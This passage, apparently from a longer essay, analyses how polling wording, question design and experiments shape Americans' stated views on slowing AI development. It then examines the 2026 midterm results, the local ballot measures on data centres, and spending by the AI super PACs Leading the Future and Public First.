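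An agreement for both countries to slow down would avoid this choice. But in an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Voters might therefore support such an agreement only if they believed inspectors could catch violations.

Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought America was ahead at all, so few people can share Amodei's belief that it is far enough ahead to slow down. Many supporters of caution must either find being behind tolerable or not have considered how caution fits with the goal of being ahead.

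### When the wording shapes the answer

Acquiescence bias, or agreement bias, is the tendency to agree with almost any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. A pollster can check for it by giving people a statement and its opposite. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI and other minds, did this with more than a thousand American adults. The statements were "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support" (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025).

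According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the first version suggested that 71% supported such regulation, and the second that 37% opposed it. At least 8% must have agreed with both versions. If the 37% really were opponents, at most 63% could have been supporters, which is still a comfortable majority but a much narrower margin than the first version suggested.

Leaving out possible answers can have a larger effect. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 3 May, probably in 2024, asked the same 1,053 people two similar questions. When the only choices were faster and slower progress, 83% chose slower. But just 50% agreed that "it would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. At least 33% of the sample therefore chose slower progress without agreeing that a significant slowdown would be good. Some probably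 wanted a small slowdown, and others may have been content with the current pace but were not offered that option.

The contrast was sharpest among independents. They preferred slower to faster progress by 80% to 20%, but only 35% agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good, while 43% disagreed. The margin of error for a subgroup is large, but a politician who saw only the first result would misjudge these voters.

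Some answers about the pace of AI are probably non-attitudes, the researchers' term for opinions that people make up on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about training AI on human judgements, summarises evidence that non-attitudes are inconsistent over time and do not predict behaviour. It also notes that results change greatly when pollsters let people say they don't know.

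TechNet's poll shows how easily a pollster can hide this uncertainty. Only 4% of its respondents had no opinion on how Trump was doing his job, but 19% had none on whether a single national standard for AI models was important. Two questions later, the pollsters asked respondents to choose between one national AI policy and 50 state policies, and reported a 71% to 29% split with no undecided answers.

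Uncertainty also varies by country and by group. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, offered "cannot assess" as an answer. In China, 6.6% of respondents chose it for all six questions, compared with 28.5% in France. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to do so. Without that option, a poll would probably have recorded views that many of these respondents did not have.

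In June 2026, 68% of Americans told Gallup they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. But someone can know a lot about using chatbots without having a settled view on how quickly companies should train the next model.

### Loaded descriptions and earlier questions

A pollster can also make one answer hard to refuse. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Time reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred it. Few people would oppose keeping such tools from terrorists, and the mention of adversaries gave people who feared China a reason to choose caution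 too. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether voters would give up a lead over China.

In a September 2023 question from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 71% said that AI's potential risks were greater than its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% chose the opposing view. Someone who expected AI to do more good than harm but still wanted caution had no suitable answer. Because the question combined two claims, the result doesn't show how many of the 71% believed both.

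Like some groups that favour caution, TechNet has used slanted wording in its polling. Its pollsters asked voters whether they agreed that making it easy for small businesses to build AI models was important for avoiding "being overtaken by China", and 62% did. The poll did not include a comparable statement about safety.

TechNet's poll gives a rough measure of how much earlier questions can influence later answers. The pollsters asked voters to choose between national and state policies, then asked a dozen more questions, most of which suggested that conflicting state laws would hurt start-ups or national security. When they repeated the original question, support for a national policy had risen from 71% to 75%, a modest change after so much one-sided material.

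The effect was larger when America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice about the pace of AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid development and 19% policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted development as quickly as possible, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17.

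This is the best evidence that the argument about China changes minds, but it probably overstates the change. Some people who hear a question for the second time guess that the pollster expects a different answer. The published results don't describe a control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the argument. The result also shows only what people thought a few minutes later.

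### Experiments and deliberation

A split-sample experiment solves the problem of the missing control group. The pollster divides people at random, gives each group a different message or wording, and compares their answers. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes such an experiment, carried out in 2018. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of three short news articles:

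- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- an arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All the groups then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. A person's answer to one statement barely predicted their answer to the other (the correlation was −0.05).

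Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed people's answers. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but didn't have the same effect. The article about staying ahead of China changed little, which is some evidence against the idea that any mention of China makes Americans want to race. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so the single clear result might partly be luck. The statements also concerned military AI, and opinions may have changed since 2018.

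The research group AI Impacts lists a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, in which people read messages for and against a pause on AI research. Afterwards, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute found almost the same split, 49% to 25%, on a legally enforced pause. Hearing the case against a pause apparently did not eliminate support for one, although the two surveys described different pauses.

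In a conjoint experiment, a more elaborate version of the same method, researchers show people invented policies with several randomly varied features and work out how each feature affects ratings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with AI regulation in seven countries. Even the less popular options scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so support for regulation did not depend on one particular design. However, agreement bias might have raised all the scores.

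All these methods record quick reactions. A deliberative poll asks people for their opinions, gives them time and information, and then asks again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what a representative group would think if it could consider an issue properly. Average opinions often change substantially, and supporters of different parties can move closer together on complicated policy questions. A preference for slower AI could therefore become stronger or weaker after deliberation.

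*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a similar exercise on rules for AI assistants. It reports that the share of participants who supported a policy rose every time after they had evaluated its individual clauses. Their faith in the public's ability to guide AI assistants also rose. Learning the details may have persuaded them, but they may also have grown attached to a policy they had just spent time on. The exercise concerned how assistants should answer difficult questions, so it doesn't show what people would decide about China or a pause.

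### What holds across wordings and sponsors

The most reliable finding is that more Americans prefer caution than speed. It appears in polls for sponsors with very different aims, including the AI Policy Institute, the Special Competitive Studies Project, Fox News and America's New Majority Project. Even after people had thought about China winning, those who wanted limits outnumbered those who wanted maximum speed by about three to two.

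The size of the preference is much less reliable. When Gallup asked about safety rules, supporters of caution outnumbered supporters of speed nine to one. But the proportion who want a slowdown can fall to half or just below when people have more answers to choose from. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of the Sentience Institute's respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Later polls by AP-NORC and others found majorities for a slowdown.

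A more detailed question does not always reduce support for slowing down AI. The same source reports that a more detailed version of the AI Policy Institute's 2023 question raised support for speeding AI up from 8% to 15% but left support for slowing it down at 72%.

Support for a pause is particularly hard to measure, ranging from 49% to 80% in the polls that AI Impacts collected. Two YouGov polls on "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" found 56% and 80% in favour, with about 20% opposed in each. The second poll left almost nobody undecided, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because strong support also differed, at 30% in one poll and 58% in the other. People with no opinion are unlikely to become strong supporters just because a pollster removed "not sure".

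Support for American leadership is also consistently high when questions don't mention a trade-off. Between 72% and 79% of respondents gave it at least some importance in the surveys by RAND, Pew and Gallup. But when questions did include a trade-off, a majority never put speed ahead of caution to secure that leadership. A third of Americans wanted maximum speed after considering the threat from China, compared with a fifth in a Fox News poll that mentioned China in only one of its two answer options. Repeated warnings about China might therefore weaken support for a slowdown without reversing it.

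## Whether people act on these opinions when they use AI and vote

Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so some people doubt that the answers mean much. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users. Economists often trust what people do over what they say as evidence of what they want, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, people who keep using ChatGPT cannot object very strongly to the race that produced it.

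Many Americans use AI regularly even though they think it is advancing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 62% of adults interact with AI at least several times a week. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. If both figures describe the same population, at least a quarter of adults belong to both groups. Some of them might never have chosen to use AI, such as people who reach a chatbot when they ring their bank. A poll that compared regular users' and non-users' views on the pace of development would better test whether people act on these opinions.

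People can consistently use AI and want its development slowed, just as they can drive fast and favour speed limits. A driver who slows down alone arrives late and makes the road hardly any safer, whereas a limit slows everybody. An office worker who gives up ChatGPT may likewise fall behind colleagues who keep using it, without slowing OpenAI down. Amodei is in a similar position when he sells Claude while asking for a law that would slow his company down.

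People can value today's AI products and still support pacing, or a ban confined to systems far beyond present ones, because neither policy would take those products away. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people draw this distinction in focus groups about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet. When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why anybody needed more, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

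Voting is a better test than shopping, because customers cannot buy a slower pace, but voters can elect people who would impose one.

### One election, 56% and 1%

Democrats won control of both chambers of the US Congress in the election of 3 November 2026. In the exit poll that CNN published, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. In the same poll, 57% said AI would mostly hurt society and 24% said it would mostly help. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites NBC's exit poll and puts the share expecting harm at two-thirds, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both figures are majorities.

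Other pollsters found AI barely mattered in how people voted. Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option" in Cygnal's post-election poll, where 1% of respondents said it drove their vote. The Cato Institute cites two similar results.

| Pollster | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll published by CNN | How large a factor AI and data centres were | Crucial 23%, major 33% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the respondent's vote | 1%, last |
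| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Gallup, autumn | The importance of 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |

A prompted question names an issue and asks how much it matters, while an unprompted one asks people what matters to them without naming any issues. Prompting raises the share of people who say an issue matters, because it reminds them of something they might not have thought of and because few people like to say that a serious subject played no part in their decision. Buchanan's word "option" suggests that Cygnal offered a list, so its question was probably not strictly unprompted. But Cygnal's voters had to choose one answer, while voters in the exit poll could call as many issues crucial as they liked.

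Suppose 100 voters all care most about the cost of living, and 56 of them also consider AI a major factor. A pollster who asks about AI by name will correctly report 56%, while one who asks for the most important issue will correctly report that none chose AI. The issues also overlap, so an Ohio voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might choose the cost of living from Cygnal's list and still tell an exit pollster that data centres were crucial.

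The low figures are a better guide to salience, which is how much an issue weighs when people vote. The Cato Institute notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption, so voters evidently called several other issues crucial too. The exit poll question also combined AI and data centres, so we can't tell how many of the 56% were thinking about frontier models.

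An issue that voters rank last can still affect a close election. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between them changes by 2 percentage points. People can also hold a firm view without voting on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

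Campaigns apparently thought that mentioning data centres would win votes. According to a Politico investigation that ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) summarises, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election. Campaigns pay for advertisements and usually test them first, so this is decent evidence of what their strategists believed, but weaker evidence that they were right. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates had spent months attacking data centres, so some of their supporters may have picked up the view from them.

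### The vote on data centres

Voters in ten states also voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side favouring limits won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other large projects.

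Across all the data center ballot measures, 77% of voters sided against development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Ohio, which had more of these measures than any other state, Sunbury banned large facilities with 79% of the vote and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, as WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports.

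These towns are not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people rarely start in places that would welcome a data centre. National polls are a better guide, and they also show opposition. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In the August survey, 65% of respondents were opposed, including 52% of Republicans.

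National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that many of the data centre restrictions voters approved apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Mother Jones therefore overstates what the measures do when it writes that voters in nine states either banned data centres or halted every planned one.

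This is weak evidence of how fast people want OpenAI or Google to train new models. A data centre brings noise and uses water and electricity whatever it is used for. People may oppose one nearby even if they are excited about AI, or accept one for the tax revenue even if they fear AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

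Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes the opposite view, that these fights over land are a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* offers some support, reporting that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. People who dislike AI can vote against a data centre even though they have no vote on the training of AI models.

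However, the proxy explanation accounts for only some of the opposition. If 76% of voters oppose a local data centre and 57% think AI will mostly hurt society, at least 19% oppose the data centre without expecting AI to be mostly harmful. The votes are strong evidence that people do not want these buildings nearby, but only weak evidence of what they think about frontier development.

### Who paid for the campaigns

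Most of the AI money in the election passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they help. Investors and an OpenAI executive launched the biggest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight and opposes overriding state laws.

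| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

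NDTV Profit reported the spending and the results. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for Andreessen and Horowitz.

By April, Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, the research group OpenSecrets counted a little over $75 million in federal filings, according to WYSU (2026). Part of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit told Axios in August that it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, according to Sludge's *AI money floods state fights over data centers* (2026).

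The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) points out that Public First also has donors whom the public cannot identify. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's nonprofit raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts must not pay for elections, but this restricts the group less than it seems to, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on everything else and save other donations for campaigns.

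HR NEWS (2026) describes the contest as one part of the AI industry against another, each with a commercial interest in the outcome. According to NDTV Profit's figures, Public First outspent Leading the Future. Politico's count is lower but also puts the groups favouring regulation ahead, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Industry leaders also had other ways to spend. Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, mostly to help Republicans, several times what both AI networks spent together. He has many interests besides AI, so his total can't be counted as spending on AI policy.

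The Brockmans cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after criticism from OpenAI employees who want stricter regulation, according to a MarketWatch report summarised in newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*.

### What the money bought

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal spending records for The Intercept a few days before the election. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which each party's voters choose their candidate. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

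One primary accounted for $21.3 million of that. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent even more to help him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who led 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the votes counted. This was Leading the Future's best-known success, but its money may not have decided the race. Lasher had the governor's endorsement, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Manhattan voters did not reject AI regulation by choosing him.

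The network may have aimed at other politicians more than at voters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says the goal was to intimidate lawmakers into staying quiet about AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, the effect would be bills that nobody introduces, which is very hard to measure. Bores thinks the attack backfired by drawing attention to AI.

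After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that by 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it on competitive races, and still had $34 million in cash. Its 41 winners are poor evidence of influence, because candidates in safe seats usually win anyway. The network may still gain their gratitude, which could be what it wanted.

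Leading the Future did badly in races where the result was in doubt. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican House candidates, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, also lost after the network spent over $500,000 on each.

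These defeats are not clear evidence of how voters feel about AI, because Republicans lost all over the country, including several whom Public First supported, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the war with Iran and its effects at home were among the top factors for voters, though he thought ties to the technology industry had not helped.

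The results are even harder to interpret because the two networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI, as Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. One praised a congresswoman from Utah by quoting Trump, and another told voters in Oregon that their representative stood up to drug companies. Voters who responded to these advertisements were not expressing an opinion about AI. Both networks seem to have decided that AI was a poor way to win votes for their candidates, although a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, did attack candidates over it.

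### Whether the industry can resist a majority

The data centre votes are the clearest case of industry spending failing to sway voters. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a stake in the issue, but even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the local campaigns won almost everywhere with far less money. Campaign spending has the least effect when people already have a firm opinion and can vote on the question directly.

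No American has had a direct vote on how fast companies may develop AI. Voters who want a slower pace have to work through Congress, where a bill must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Companies that want to be left alone only need the bill to fail at one of these points. Companies have done worse when they needed Congress to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the industry had pushed for. The industry therefore seems better at blocking laws than at winning them, but Congress fails to pass most bills, so the lack of a law doesn't prove that lobbying stopped it.

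At the start of December 2026, there was still no federal limit on how fast American companies could train frontier models. The newly elected Congress would not meet until January 2027, and Trump would remain president for two years after that. The Cato Institute expected the White House, which prefers companies to regulate themselves, to oppose Democratic proposals for broad regulation. It thought agreement was more likely on narrower subjects such as privacy, chatbots and children's safety. Laws on those subjects would do little to slow frontier development.

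The new majority will be able to investigate without Trump's consent. Its committees can order companies to hand over documents. Senator Ed Markey said the companies would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. A committee could, for example, demand OpenAI's internal emails from before the attack on Hugging Face.

Most American AI law comes from the states, where legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote important AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House.

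It is unclear whether Congress will override these laws. The White House proposed a national framework in March 2026 that would override them, and Build American AI urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The election probably made adoption less likely, since Democrats now have the votes to block the framework.

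Restrictions on data centres could slow AI more than any of these laws, though few people who voted for the restrictions gave that as their reason. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres statewide. In Texas, where the industry had planned to build heavily, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to halt construction. Developers short of computing power would have to train fewer or smaller models, or build elsewhere. Google has already announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.
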